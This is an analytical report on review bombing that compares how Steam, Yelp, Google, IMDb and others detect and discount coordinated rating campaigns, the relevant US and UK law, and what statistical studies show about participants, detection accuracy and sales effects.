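Valve first tried giving buyers more information. In September 2017 it added a graph of positive and negative reviews over time to each game's store page, so buyers could see when a low score came from one bad week, though all the reviews still counted. A few months later Valve changed how Steam decides which reviews are most helpful and made the ones it displays more representative of a game's overall score, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve still trying to stop Steam user review manipulation* reported. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve to remove "off topic" review bombs from Steam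 user scores* argued that the graphs gave angry reviewers even more attention.

In March 2019 Valve began excluding off-topic review bombs from Steam review scores. Its software monitors reviews of every game on Steam in close to real time and alerts staff to unusual activity. The software doesn't identify the cause, so staff look through reviews and community discussions to find it. If they conclude that the reviews are unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game, they mark the dates of the wave, tell the developer and drop every review posted in that period from the score. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reprints Valve's full policy statement.

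The excluded reviews stay readable on the page. An asterisk on the graph marks the period, and users can change a setting to include all such reviews in the scores they see. Valve also ran the software over Steam's entire history and found many unusual periods, few of which were off-topic review bombs. It decided not to apply the new rule to old campaigns, based partly on talks with companies that had been targeted.

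Suppose a game has 20,000 reviews, 90% of them positive, and a campaign adds 5,000 negative ones. During the same period, 400 people unconnected to the campaign also review the game, and 90% of them like it.

| | Positive reviews | All reviews | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 18,000 | 20,000 | 90% |
| With every review counted | 18,360 | 25,400 | 72.3% |
| With the marked period excluded | 18,000 | 20,000 | 90% |
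| With only the campaign's reviews excluded | 18,360 | 20,400 | 90% |

Excluding the period restores the right score and the game's "Very Positive" label. It also discards the 400 sincere reviews, about 7% of those posted in the period. This doesn't distort the score here because those reviewers liked the game exactly as much as earlier reviewers did.

Excluding the campaign period raises the 30-day score much more. If the campaign lasted ten days and the game normally receives 40 reviews a day, the past month would include 1,200 ordinary reviews and 5,000 hostile ones, and the recent score would fall to about 17%. Excluding the ten days would bring it back to 90%, based on the remaining 800 reviews.

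Excluding reviews from the period of a campaign makes the score less accurate if sincere opinion changes during that period. Suppose a smaller game has 500 reviews, 90% of them positive, and its developer releases a faulty update in the same week as a campaign about something else. Another 100 ordinary players review the game that week, and only 40 recommend it. Counting their reviews would lower the score to about 82%, but excluding the week keeps it at 90%, so new buyers can't see the problem in the score until more people complain. Valve accepts losing sincere reviews in this way. It says that its staff cannot feasibly read every review and that review bombs are usually temporary, so the score should remain accurate.

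Valve handled 44 off-topic review bombs between March 2019 and the end of that year. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020) could identify only the one against the *Borderlands* series and doubted whether Valve was helping small developers as much as large publishers. The flagged games that Ribeiro later found include lesser-known ones such as *Tools Up!*, which partly eases that doubt. But Steamworks still advises developers who think they are under attack to contact Valve, and a large publisher is more likely to know whom to contact there.

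### Are complaints about copy protection off-topic?

Every exclusion depends on what Valve's staff consider relevant to a game. Valve says it had long debates about complaints over copy protection (DRM) and changes to the end-user licence agreement (EULA), the terms a buyer must accept to play. It decided to treat review bombs about either as off-topic.

Valve reasons that the score should predict whether the next buyer will be happy. It argues that DRM and licence terms are technically not part of the game and that the "general" player cares less about them than the reviewers do. If most buyers never notice a game's copy protection, thousands of negative reviews about it will make the score a worse guide for them. Valve adds that players who do care are often willing to look further before they buy, and they can still read the reviews.

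Many customers disliked this. One commenter at GamingOnLinux (2019) asked whether Valve was fighting the "anti-consumer" Epic store by becoming more anti-consumer itself. Another, who broadly approved of the policy, suggested that Valve label each wave by topic, such as DRM, licence changes, jokes or politics, and let users choose which topics should affect the scores they see. The existing setting only lets users include every off-topic wave or none. Valve's staff already have to identify the topic of each wave, so labelling them might not take much more work.

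The claim that DRM is not part of the game is the weakest step in Valve's argument. For buyers of *Spore* who had used up their three activations, the copy protection determined whether they could play at all. Licence terms can matter just as much, because a company can change them after people have paid. Sony's account rule for *Helldivers 2*, which looked like a change of terms, would have shut some owners out of the game.

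Most buyers do not look into DRM, but they may still care about it. Some may not know that they should check, like the *Spore* reviewer who learned of the DRM from other people's Amazon reviews. A shopper who sees only a "Very Positive" label has no particular reason to search for reviews excluded from the rating.

Valve could test its claim, since it can see who asks for a refund. If people who bought a game after its publisher added DRM were as likely to keep and recommend it as earlier buyers, Valve would be right to treat the protest as a poor predictor of later buyers' satisfaction. Its 2019 statement refers to what the general player prefers but gives no figures.

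Valve's guidance is also hard to reconcile with the ruling. On Steamworks, Valve tells developers that reviews reflecting how customers feel about "the business practices" around a game are valid feedback. It adds that a single review that moderators mark as off-topic becomes less visible but still counts toward the score. A complaint about DRM therefore counts in a quiet week but not in a week when 5,000 others post the same complaint and Valve marks that week as off-topic. This makes some sense as a defence against campaigns, but the complaint's relevance to buyers cannot justify it, because that relevance is the same in both weeks.

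The *Borderlands* case suggests that Valve was not simply protecting sales, from which it takes a share. Those reviewers were in effect taking Valve's side against a competitor, and Valve excluded their reviews anyway. The decision is also easier to defend than the one on DRM, because where the sequel was sold had no effect on how *Borderlands 2* played. Valve's test works reasonably well for disputes like this one, but poorly for complaints about conditions that every buyer has to accept.

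### Freezing a page

Yelp's rules require every review to describe a first-hand experience, so a one-star rating from someone who has never been to the restaurant breaks them, whatever the reason for it. When a business is in the news or goes viral, Yelp looks for an unusual jump in activity on the business's page. Its staff can then temporarily stop anyone from posting there and put up an alert reminding visitors of the rule, as they did in the Altoona McDonald's case.

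In 2025 Yelp placed more than 1,190 Unusual Activity Alerts on American business pages. It also placed 266 Public Attention Alerts, which are for businesses accused of discrimination or targeted by it. The combined total was 58% higher than in 2024. Yelp removed more than 80,000 reviews in connection with the 2025 alerts, an average of about 55 per alert, so most of these review waves were far smaller than the famous review bombings. Viral social media posts caused three quarters of the incidents.

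A freeze also blocks real customers. Somebody who got food poisoning at a restaurant on the day it became famous cannot warn others on Yelp until the page reopens. On Steam, a buyer with a real complaint about a game could still post a review for others to read, though it would not count toward the score. But Yelp's customers can usually post later, while the Steam review stays out of the score. Its author can choose a calculation that includes it, but this changes only the score that author sees.

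Yelp also filters reviews every day, whether or not a business is in the news. Its software uses hundreds of signals to decide which reviews to recommend, and no employee can override it for a particular business. Of roughly 22 million reviews posted in 2025, the software recommended about 70% and did not recommend 17%, which Yelp leaves out of businesses' star ratings. Staff removed 11%, and reviewers took down the other 2%. The automatic filter affects many more reviews than the alerts do, though most of what it catches is unrelated to organized campaigns.

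Google Maps adopted a similar freeze in 2026. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, April 2026) explains that Google now responds to a sudden spike of spam reviews by removing the fake ones, pausing new reviews, alerting the owner and showing visitors a banner that gives the reason. Google designed the change partly to stop extortionists who post fake one-star reviews and demand payment to take them down. Small businesses are especially vulnerable because a few dozen ratings can sharply lower an average based on a hundred.

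### Deleting ratings

Google relies on deletion more than the other large platforms do. In 2025 it blocked or removed more than 292 million Maps reviews that broke its rules, and published more than a billion. Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* puts the 2024 figure for blocked or removed reviews at over 240 million, most of which nobody else ever saw. The totals don't show whether the increase came from people posting more rule-breaking reviews or from Google catching a larger share of them.

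In 2025 Google blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews on Google Play, some of which would have raised an app's score and others lowered it. Google says it prevented an average drop of half a star for apps targeted by review bombing, but it does not say how many apps that covers or how it estimated the drop. TikTok lost far more in 2020, 3.3 stars, so most of the recent campaigns were probably either much weaker or stopped earlier.

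Developers can also request deletions by reporting a review to Google, where a specialist decides within a few business days whether it breaks the store's posting policy. If it does not, the review stays and the developer cannot report it again, according to Google's *Report inappropriate reviews*. This protects critics from a company that dislikes them, but it works one review at a time and would do little against a campaign of a hundred thousand reviews.

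Anyone can still read the reviews that Valve excluded from Steam's scores and decide whether it was right, but after Google deletes a wave of reviews, outsiders can no longer examine them to see how many were fake. This difference hardly mattered for TikTok, where the original grievance was against YouTube. It did matter for Robinhood, because many of the deleted reviews probably came from customers with a genuine complaint about the product.

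Google Play also gives recent ratings more weight than old ones, so the score reflects the current version of an app. A campaign that gets past the filters will therefore do more harm at first than it would to a lifetime average, but the harm will fade sooner as newer ratings come in.

### Weighting votes by a secret formula

IMDb accepts every vote but publishes a weighted average, and it may apply different weights when it detects unusual voting. Staff told a filmmaker who posts on the site's forum as VaDirector that IMDb keeps the method secret to help it remain effective.

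Weighting made a large difference to the IMDb score of the live-action remake of *The Little Mermaid*. In May 2023, many users gave the film the lowest rating in a campaign linked to racist anger about its Black lead actress, Halle Bailey. IMDb posted a notice about unusual voting and showed a weighted score of 7.0 out of 10, while the plain average was 4.7, as Baker-Whitelaw reported in the Daily Dot.

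The size of that correction gives a hint about the formula. Fortune (2023) counted about 13,000 one-star ratings among more than 33,000. If 39% of the votes were ones and the average of all votes was 4.7, then the average of the others was:

(4.7 − 0.39 × 1) / 0.61 ≈ 7.1

So IMDb's 7.0 is close to what it would have got by ignoring nearly every one-star vote. The two reports may have used counts from slightly different times, and other formulas could give the same result. But if IMDb did something like this, it also ignored votes from people who saw the film and thought it was terrible.

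*Snow White* carried the same kind of IMDb warning in 2025 and still had a score of 1.5. IMDb may have found that more of the hostile votes were genuine, or the votes may have been so lopsided that no reasonable weighting could have raised the score much. Nobody outside the company can tell which, so the warning does little to help readers judge how far to trust the score.

Some users want IMDb to reveal more about how it adjusts ratings. VaDirector argued that filmmakers would avoid what the site penalized if they knew what it was, and that the secrecy was unfair to independent productions without a $150 million budget. A small film's early votes often come from friends and crew, and may resemble coordinated voting. Another user, ClownFartTaco, asked for the weighted and unweighted averages side by side. IMDb staff told a third user, AGH123, that the site does show all votes unaltered in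 the breakdown of a title's ratings, and applies its countermeasures only to the main score.

Keeping the rules for discounting votes secret makes cheating harder. If cheaters knew that IMDb discounted new accounts, for instance, they would use old ones. A platform can get some of the same protection without hiding anything, for example by publishing a median, which extreme votes move less than an average.

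### A separate score for each language

In 2025 Steam began calculating scores for individual languages in addition to the overall score. A game qualifies if it has at least 2,000 reviews in total, and it gets a score for each language with at least 200, according to WN Hub's *The rating of games on Steam is now calculated*. Valve said players in different regions can have different opinions of the same game, and a single score doesn't show those differences. A bad translation, for instance, matters only to people who read that language.

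Scoring each language separately also limits the effect of some review bombs. For example, a game might have 6,000 reviews in English and 4,000 in Chinese, 90% of them positive in each language. If players then post 3,000 negative reviews in Chinese, the overall score drops to 69% and the Chinese score to 51%, but the English score stays at 90%. Valve doesn't have to decide whether the complaint is on topic, and it doesn't discard any sincere reviews.

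The split can also hurt the developer, because Chinese buyers now see the lower figure instead of the overall 69%. If the protest is about a missing or poor translation, the lower figure puts pressure on the developer in the market where the fault matters, which seems fair to buyers and useful to the protesters. If the protest is about an insult to a national leader, as with *Devotion*, the split protects sales abroad but worsens the damage at home.

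Separate scores for each language do not help against a campaign in the game's main language, and most of the well-known English-language campaigns would have been just as visible under this system. Players who want to reach foreign buyers can also write in English. Games with fewer than 2,000 reviews don't get separate scores, which excludes most small developers.

### What the law forbids companies to suppress

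American and British law limit how far companies can go in removing criticism. In each country, these limits are part of the measures that prohibit fake reviews, and they do not require a platform to publish everything it receives.

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule forbids a business to imply that the reviews it displays of goods or services it sells are most or all of those it received if it has withheld some for being negative. A shop that published its four- and five-star reviews and quietly withheld the rest would break the rule. A business may still withhold reviews for reasons such as abuse, private information, a reasonable belief that a review is fake, or content wholly unrelated to what the business offers, as long as it applies the same criteria to praise and criticism.

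The rule also bans the use of groundless legal threats, physical threats, intimidation or knowingly false public accusations to prevent a review or get one removed. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids most standard contract terms that forbid customers to post honest reviews. Yelp posts public alerts about businesses that appear to be trying to suppress reviews in these ways. It posted six in 2025, mostly because of lawsuits, threats and gag clauses.

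Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, bans publishing reviews in a misleading way. Its examples include removing negative reviews while keeping positive ones, doing the reverse, and giving either kind more prominence. The ban also covers information derived from reviews, such as an average star rating. Those who publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A platform in Britain can therefore be penalized both for leaving up a wave of fake reviews and for removing genuine criticism along with it.

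How a platform discounts a campaign affects its legal position, because some methods leave the criticism in public view and others do not.

| Platform | What it does to a suspected campaign | Can readers still see the ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Leaves a marked period out of the score | Yes |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Leaves unverified ratings out of the main score | Yes |
| IMDb | Changes the weight of votes | As totals for each rating |
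| Yelp | Removes reviews and pauses new ones | No, if Yelp removed them |
| Google Play and Google Maps | Remove reviews and pause new ones | No, if Google removed them |

Steam sells the games, but it looks fairly safe under the American rule because it hides none of the excluded reviews. The British ban on misleading scores could apply to it more directly. Valve can reply that it marks the excluded period, drops praise and criticism alike, and lets users restore both. It can also cite Ribeiro's finding that it has flagged waves of praise as well as complaints. IMDb would find it harder to show that it treats ratings even-handedly without revealing its formula.

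Valve's decision to keep the reviews readable matters most for complaints about copy protection. Nobody can start a copy-protected game without accepting the protection, so if Valve deleted these complaints and let customers think they were seeing every review, it could hardly defend itself by calling the complaints wholly unrelated to the game.

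## What statistical studies show about review bombs

Valve leaves excluded reviews on the page and marks their dates, so outsiders can study who posted them. In the largest such study, Ribeiro found that the reviewers were mostly established players rather than people using throwaway accounts. Software detects review bombs only moderately well. Their effect on sales is hardest to measure because the ratings usually arrive at the same time as the scandal that prompted them.

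### Who posts during a review bomb on Steam

The 11,800,720 reviews that Ribeiro's abstract counts as review bombing are all the reviews the 89 affected games had ever received. Only 292,916 of them, about 2.5%, date from the periods that Valve marked, and 124,703 of those recommended the game. Even the smaller figure overstates the campaigns, because it includes everyone who reviewed a game in those periods, whether they were protesting, defending the game or unaware of the dispute.

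Ribeiro treats all these reviewers, about 260,000 people, as participants and compares them with 7.1 million others who reviewed the same games only at other times. The two groups look similar. Participants had played for slightly longer and had reviewed a median of five games, compared with seven for the others. Reviews were equally short during and outside the waves, with about 70% under 100 characters. The clearest difference is that participants recommended a smaller share of the games they reviewed. Only about 10% of participants posted in more than one wave, and 1.38% in more than two, so there is little sign that the same group moves from one target to the next.

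Some of this similarity comes from the method. If four in ten of the "participants" were recommending the game, an unusual trait among the protesters would only slightly shift the median for the whole group. Players of *War Thunder*, a free game of tank and aircraft battles, could also have shifted the medians on their own. The game drew close to 100,000 reviews in 44 days in 2023 after changes to its in-game economy, which is about a third of all the reviews in the sample. Separate medians for each wave would be a better guide.

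The 89 waves also stem from fewer than 89 disputes. Ribeiro dates 38 of them to 2022 and suggests that the war in Ukraine explains the jump, since several developers took public positions on it. Players review bombed five games by the Polish studio CD Projekt Red over its stance on the war. Six Paradox games were also affected, and Chinese players attacked several of them over how they showed Chinese territory. A player who posted the same protest on two CD Projekt Red games counts as joining two waves, so some of the 10% may have taken part in only one dispute.

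The timing of the waves helps explain why the reviewers were so experienced. About 88% of the waves came more than a year after the game's release, so players had had time to get to know it. Most of the targeted games were usually well reviewed. In ordinary periods, fewer than one in five reviews were negative for about 80% of the games, but this was true of only about 8% during the waves.

The waves varied widely in size. For 40% of the games, the marked period accounted for less than 1% of all their reviews. *Halo Infinite* received 898 reviews during its wave, a quarter of a percent of its total. At the other extreme, the cooking game *Feed the Cups* received 7,752 reviews in about a month, nearly 60% of its total, after its developer made sexist remarks in an interview.

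The text of a negative review is a poor guide to why the reviewer was angry. Ribeiro used software to sort the negative reviews by theme, and 75% of those it could classify accused someone of fraud or demanded a refund. Both themes appeared in reviews of 87 of the 89 games, whatever the dispute was about. One Russian reviewer of *Euro Truck Simulator 2* told the developer to stay out of politics, then wished for a refund. The software could classify only about half of the negative reviews, so the true mix of complaints may differ.

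Some protesters recommended the game they were protesting about. Players of *Total War: Rome II* posted positive reviews full of misogynistic complaints about an update that they believed had added more female generals. Ribeiro suspects that such reviewers were trying to avoid detection, but they may simply have liked the game and recommended it honestly. Anyone who counts only negative ratings will miss these reviews.

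### Attackers and defenders of *The Last of Us Part II*

The best-studied single case, *The Last of Us Part II*, looks very different. About two fifths of the English-language Metacritic reviews that Cantone and colleagues analysed appeared in the first four days. Very low scores dominated the first four to six days, while very high scores arrived more steadily and outnumbered them by July.

Accounts that had reviewed nothing else made up 79% of the wave, but they were less harsh than the others. They gave the game an average of 5.15, compared with 4.63 from accounts with other reviews. If Metacritic had ignored the one-time reviewers, the average of the English reviews would have fallen from about 5.0 to 4.6, so a filter against new accounts would have slightly helped the attackers.

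The reason is counter-bombing. Cantone and colleagues searched the reviews for words connected with several themes. They found 7,126 reviews that used political language, with an average score of 3.05. They also found 20,060 that commented on what other people were saying about the game, for example by accusing critics or other users of dishonesty. These reviews, which they call "meta-opinions", had an average score of 5.93, and 39% of them gave the game a ten. Many defenders were therefore responding to the attack at least as much as to the game, and some might never have rated it otherwise.

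The defenders' reviews were about as limited in vocabulary as the attackers'. Among people who gave a 10, the share who had written other reviews fell as the weeks passed, which did not happen at any other score. News of the controversy may have brought in newcomers. Cantone and colleagues also consider sock puppets or a publicity campaign for the game, and their data cannot rule out either. A single case also cannot show how often a review bomb provokes a defence.

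The search for signs of fakery flagged under 4% of the English reviews, including any that repeated a word more than twice in a row. An angry player might well write "horrible horrible horrible", so some of the flagged reviews may be genuine. The search also covered only written reviews. Metacritic lets people leave a score without text and doesn't show who left it. Anyone running fifty accounts would save a lot of effort by leaving only scores, so fakes could be more common among these ratings, which nobody outside Metacritic can examine.

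### Why the two studies disagree

Ribeiro says Steam keeps outsiders away by requiring reviewers to own the game. Steam requires only that they have played it, but an outsider must still install and launch the game before reviewing it, while Metacritic requires only an account. This difference in rules probably explains much of the difference in who took part on each site.

It doesn't explain all of it. People open Steam accounts to buy and play games, and may write a few reviews along the way. They open Metacritic accounts mainly to rate something, so someone with ten years and 2,000 hours of play on Steam could still look like a newcomer on Metacritic.

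One-time reviewers are probably common on Metacritic anyway. *Quando as Avaliações Viram Bombas*, an earlier study of the site by Ribeiro, Pimentel and Melo, counted about 669,000 reviews by some 330,000 ordinary users, an average of two each. Cantone and colleagues give no figure for a game without a controversy, so it is hard to say how unusual 79% is.

The games also differed in age, which affects how long reviewers could have played them. *The Last of Us Part II* had thousands of reviews by its second day on sale, when nobody could have played it for 125 hours. Most of the waves Ribeiro studied hit games that had been out for years. A fair comparison would need a launch-week review bomb on Steam or a later one on Metacritic.

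Despite these differences, both studies found that most people in a wave appear to be real and that their accounts look much like those of other people rating the same product.

### How well software can detect a bomb

Detection studies usually report an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that are flagged. The Metacritic study by Ribeiro and colleagues is small enough to work through as an example. They compiled a list of 31 bombed games, mostly from press and online lists of famous cases, and used software to divide 1,645 games into two groups.

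| | On the list of bombed games | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Software put it in the "bombed" group | 15 | 11 |
| Software put it in the other group | 16 | 1,603 |

Precision is 15 out of 26, or 58%. Recall is 15 out of 31, or 48%. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.577 × 0.484 / (0.577 + 0.484) ≈ 0.53

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. Accuracy would be misleading here. The software classified 98.4% of the games correctly, but a program that labeled every game as not review-bombed would have been right 98.1% of the time, with an F1 of 0 because it found no bombs.

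The software grouped games by how many reviews and ratings they had, how similar the reviews were, and how much abuse and swearing the reviews contained. Games in the "bombed" group had nearly 19 times as many reviews as the rest. This is a weakness, because a popular game that hasn't been review bombed also gets many reviews. The researchers also tried several grouping methods and kept the one that best matched their list, without testing it on other games, so 0.53 may be too high.

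Some of the software's apparent errors were mistakes in the list. The software missed *Bastion* and *Toy Soldiers* because Metacritic had already deleted the hostile reviews, and it missed *Borderlands 3* because the review bomb took place on Steam. Two games counted as false alarms, *FIFA 20* and *Baldur's Gate 3*, had been review bombed. Correcting those five entries would raise F1 to about 0.61.

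In later work on Steam, Ribeiro tried to identify when an attack happened as well as its target. He divided each game's history into 30-day windows and labeled a window a bomb if at least one day fell within a period that Valve had marked. This produced 148 bomb windows and 8,661 ordinary ones. He then used a language model to turn each review into 384 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The average for a window roughly represents what players were talking about that month.

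Ribeiro added ten measures, including the share of negative reviews and the share of nearly identical texts, and trained several programs to tell the bombs from the other windows. The best program, which combines hundreds of small decision trees, had a precision of 68%, a recall of 69% and an F1 of 0.678 (0.67 in the abstract). Before the test, he had removed all windows with fewer than 10% negative reviews, including 15 of the bombs. If those count as missed, recall drops to about 62%.

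Three signals helped most:

- The month's reviews were about something unusual for that game.
- A high share of them were negative.
- The subject had changed abruptly since the month before.

The share of a game's reviews posted within the window ranked only eighth among the ten added measures. Launches and big discounts also bring surges, which may be why a surge alone is weak evidence of a review bomb. With otherwise identical settings, ignoring positive reviews raised the program's F1 from 0.48 to 0.68.

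Classifying reviews one at a time failed almost completely, with an F1 score of at most 0.17. A furious review reads much the same whether or not a campaign prompted it. Organization shows up in the pattern across many reviews, which is a reason to discount a whole period, as Valve does, even though that discounts sincere reviews too.

The score of 0.678 probably overstates how well the program would do in daily use, partly because it relied on data that a platform wouldn't have in the middle of a wave. To decide whether a month was unusual, the program compared it with the game's entire history, including everything people wrote afterwards, and another measure compared it with the following month.

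The other reason is that bombs are much rarer in practice than in the test. The test had far too few windows to cover the 83,420 Steam games with reviews, and the windows seem to come only from the 89 games that were bombed at some point. The program wrongly flagged about 1.1% of ordinary windows. If it monitored 8,000 games a month and made errors at the same rate, it would raise about 88 false alarms a month, while even in 2022, the busiest year in Ribeiro's data, there were only about three real waves a month. Somebody would still have to read the reviews before acting, as Valve's staff do.

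### What the labels teach a detector

Each of these programs learns from someone's list of review bombs, and its score measures agreement with that list. Valve marks a wave of reviews only if it considers the complaints off-topic, and Ribeiro then dropped seven more games that lacked an outside grievance. Unsurprisingly, then, an unusual subject was the best clue. A program trained this way will tend to miss an organized campaign about a bug. It may also treat complaints about copy protection as an attack, because Valve does.

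Valve's labels are also incomplete. The whole sample contains 168,213 negative reviews, fewer than the 200,000 that Ribeiro reports for *Helldivers 2* alone, so the best-known review bomb on Steam cannot be fully in it. Valve said it had dealt with 44 off-topic bombs in 2019, but Ribeiro has nine for that year. Even if all 29 games he discarded were from 2019, the total would be only 38. Part of the gap may be because he recorded one marked period per game, so a game bombed twice would count once. Valve also applied the label wrongly, for example to *Chicken Bomb*, a game that had received only six reviews in total.

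A different choice of labels can make detection look much easier. Coronado-Blázquez (2024), in *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, reports 88% accuracy from the text of reviews alone. He selected 68 games that critics had rated at least 4 points higher than users on a 10-point scale, and counted any review of those games with a score of 0 or 1 as part of a bomb.

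This definition doesn't require coordination. A critically praised game that crashes on most home computers would qualify, and so would every buyer who angrily gave it a zero. *The Last of Us Part II*, with a user score of 5.7, would have needed at least 97 out of 100 from critics to qualify, which very few games get. The program probably learned to recognize anger, and it still missed 27% of the reviews it was supposed to find. Its 88% is higher than Ribeiro's 0.678, but the two figures describe different tasks, and the program is not the better detector.

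An AI company trying to detect an organized wave of thumbs-down ratings would often lack the most useful of these signals, because many people who click a thumb don't write a comment. It could instead examine the conversations they rated. But it would have no public list of past campaigns to learn from, and would have to decide for itself which waves of complaints were illegitimate.

### What bombs do to sales and use

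The studies with the strongest designs are not about review bombs. Anderson and Magruder's 2012 study of restaurants on Yelp, which Fernandes (2017) summarises in *Playing the Online Word-of-Mouth System*, comes closest to an experiment. Yelp rounded each restaurant's average to the nearest half-star, so restaurants with averages of 3.24 and 3.26 would show 3 and 3.5 stars. The study compared restaurants just above and just below the rounding cutoffs to separate the effect of the stars from that of the food's quality. An extra half-star made a restaurant sell out 19 percentage points more often.

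So a published rating can change what people buy, even if nothing else about the product changes. The effect was larger where diners had little other information. Shoppers have more information about a famous review bomb because they can read in the news why the score fell, which may make them less likely to take it at face value, but an obscure restaurant or game gets no such coverage.

Fernandes tried something similar on Steam in a master's project. In September 2016, Valve stopped counting reviews from players who had used keys, which changed many scores overnight for reasons unrelated to any scandal. Fernandes matched games whose scores had changed with similar games whose scores had not, then compared how their numbers of owners grew. The difference was not statistically significant, even when he changed the period and the definition of an affected game.

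This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the affected scores fell by only 1.8 percentage points on average, too little to change most games' labels. The main analysis covers a single month, in which a game's total number of owners barely changes, and the ownership figures are estimates from samples of player profiles. The project could easily have missed a moderate effect. A review bomb can lower a recent score by fifty points or more, and the project provides little evidence about the effect of a drop that large.

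The largest study is *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026), which was peer-reviewed. It covered 58 million reviews of 40,570 apps that had reached the top 1,500 in China's App Store between November 2018 and October 2019. Apple had filtered out about 10% of the reviews, and the researchers classified 86% of those, or about five million, as manipulated.

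Doubling the number of manipulated five-star reviews was associated with an 11.1% improvement in an app's sales ranking, or 82 places, within a week. Doubling the number of manipulated one-star reviews was also associated with an improvement, of 9.2% or 68 places. Gu and colleagues suggest that shoppers easily recognized the fake one-star reviews, whose wording differed from that of genuine reviews more than the fake five-star reviews' did, and ignored their content. The extra reviews still made the app more visible. After about a month, as Apple removed the fakes, the effect turned negative, and the distortion could take six months to disappear.

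The study's design does not rule out that the apps' rise in the chart may have prompted the fake reviews, since someone who wants to hurt a competitor has more reason to attack an app that is already climbing. The study also depends on Apple's judgement of which reviews to filter, much as Ribeiro's depends on Valve's.

Even if the finding is right, it does not fully apply to review bombs, because Gu and colleagues studied fake reviews that shoppers could spot. The people who protested against *Helldivers 2* were mostly customers describing a real rule, so shoppers had good reason to take them seriously. The finding fits better with cases such as *Starsand Island*, where the reviews looked fake. Manipulation also had less effect on paid apps, which shoppers presumably examine more carefully, and most of the famous targets on Steam cost money.

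Anyone can see how many people are playing a Steam game, so player numbers could stand in for scarce sales data. A researcher could use the months before a bomb to forecast how many people would have played without it, and compare the forecast with what happened. But an unpopular update can both drive players away and provoke the reviews. *War Thunder* might have lost players over its new prices even if Steam had had no reviews. Identifying bombs by weeks with unusually low scores makes this problem worse, because it mixes campaigns with ordinary reactions to bad updates. A fall in player numbers after such a week is therefore poor evidence that the reviews caused it.

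According to *How Steam Reviews Impact Game Sales* (Понікарчик, 2026), the analysis firm GameDiscoverCo surveyed nearly 3,800 active Steam users in 2026. Of these, 40.5% said they always checked reviews before buying, and 32% said they mostly did. A score of "Mixed" or lower put off 30.8%, and another 20.3% were wary of anything below "Very Positive".

Понікарчик's conclusion that a "Mixed" label drives away half of a game's potential buyers is too strong, because people who hesitate may still buy, and shoppers often don't do what they say they do. The answers about recent scores are more relevant to review bombs. When a game's recent score was worse than its lifetime score, 47.4% said they allowed for the possibility of short-lived complaints or a review bomb, and 32.9% said they looked closely into the reasons. If these answers reflect what they do, many regular Steam users have learned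 to discount a sudden drop without Valve's help, although newer or less attentive shoppers may not have.

Valve is the only source here with both the sales figures and a record of the review bombs. Valve tells developers in its Steamworks guide that it has not seen a correlation between review bombs and purchasing. It gives no numbers and doesn't say which bombs it looked at or for how long, and the guide is meant partly to calm developers under attack. The claim still deserves some weight, because Valve would also lose money if bombs drove buyers away, so it has good reason to check.

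The lack of a correlation could also result from opposite effects that cancel out. A scandal puts some buyers off while the publicity brings others in, and a publisher may cut the price to limit the damage. Valve's policy of removing off-topic review bombs from the score may also be preventing the harm that Valve says it hasn't seen. If so, its statement would be true of Steam but would be a poor guide to what happens in a store that counts every rating.

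Valve could measure how much of a review bomb's damage to sales comes from the score itself by comparing sales in the days just before and just after many decisions to exclude a wave of reviews. Each exclusion restores the score at once, but the dispute and the news coverage continue as before.

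## How much an organized minority can move a score

How far a group can lower a company's score is mostly arithmetic. It depends on how many other people rate and how the platform combines the ratings. How much the lower score costs the company is uncertain.

### Few people rate, so each rating counts for more

Suppose a million people use a chatbot and each has ten conversations a month. If ordinary users rate 1% of their conversations, they produce 100,000 ratings. A group of 1,000 people who rate all of their conversations adds 10,000 more, or 9.1% of the new total, even if every member rates honestly and uses only one account. The group makes up 0.1% of users, and each member has a hundred times the influence of an ordinary user.

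The share of uses after which someone leaves a rating is the feedback rate. If a group makes up a share *a* of users and rates at rate *g*, while everyone else rates at rate *f*, then:

group's share of ratings = *a* × *g* / (*a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

The result is very sensitive to *f*, and the 1% above is only an illustration.

| Ordinary users' feedback rate | Their ratings in a month | Share cast by the group of 1,000 |
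|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 50% |

A group can move a score far more by concentrating on one subject. If other people rate the answers to a particular question 50 times a month, and each of the group's 1,000 members rates one such answer that month, the group casts 1,000 of the 1,050 votes, or 95%.

A company could limit the group's overall share by counting only one rating per account each month. An ordinary user who has ten conversations and a 1% chance of rating each one has about a 9.6% chance of rating at least one, so about 95,600 ordinary ratings would still count. The group's share would drop from 9.1% to about 1%. It would drop less if a few enthusiasts give most of the ordinary ratings, which seems likely. The limit would change nothing on the single question, because each member needs only one vote there.

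### Means, medians and thumbs

Suppose 1,000 people have rated an app. Of these, 700 gave it five stars, 200 gave it four and 100 gave it two, for a mean of 4.5. If a campaign adds 100 one-star ratings, the mean drops to 4.18. The median, the middle rating when all are sorted, stays at 5. The campaign would need 401 one-star ratings to lower the median to 4, and 1,001 to lower it to 1.

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must control to push a result as far as they like. It is 50% for the median but practically zero for the mean when the numbers have no upper limit, since one false entry of a trillion dollars would ruin an average of incomes. Star ratings have limits, so the mean of an app's ratings is harder to distort. If one-star campaigners cast a share *s* of all ratings, a mean of *m* falls by *s* × (*m*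 − 1), which here is 0.091 × 3.5, or about 0.32.

The median's steadiness can also hide genuine complaints. In the example, 399 real customers could give the app one star after a bad update without moving the median from 5. With a median, most popular apps would show the same score nearly all the time, so shoppers would learn little from it.

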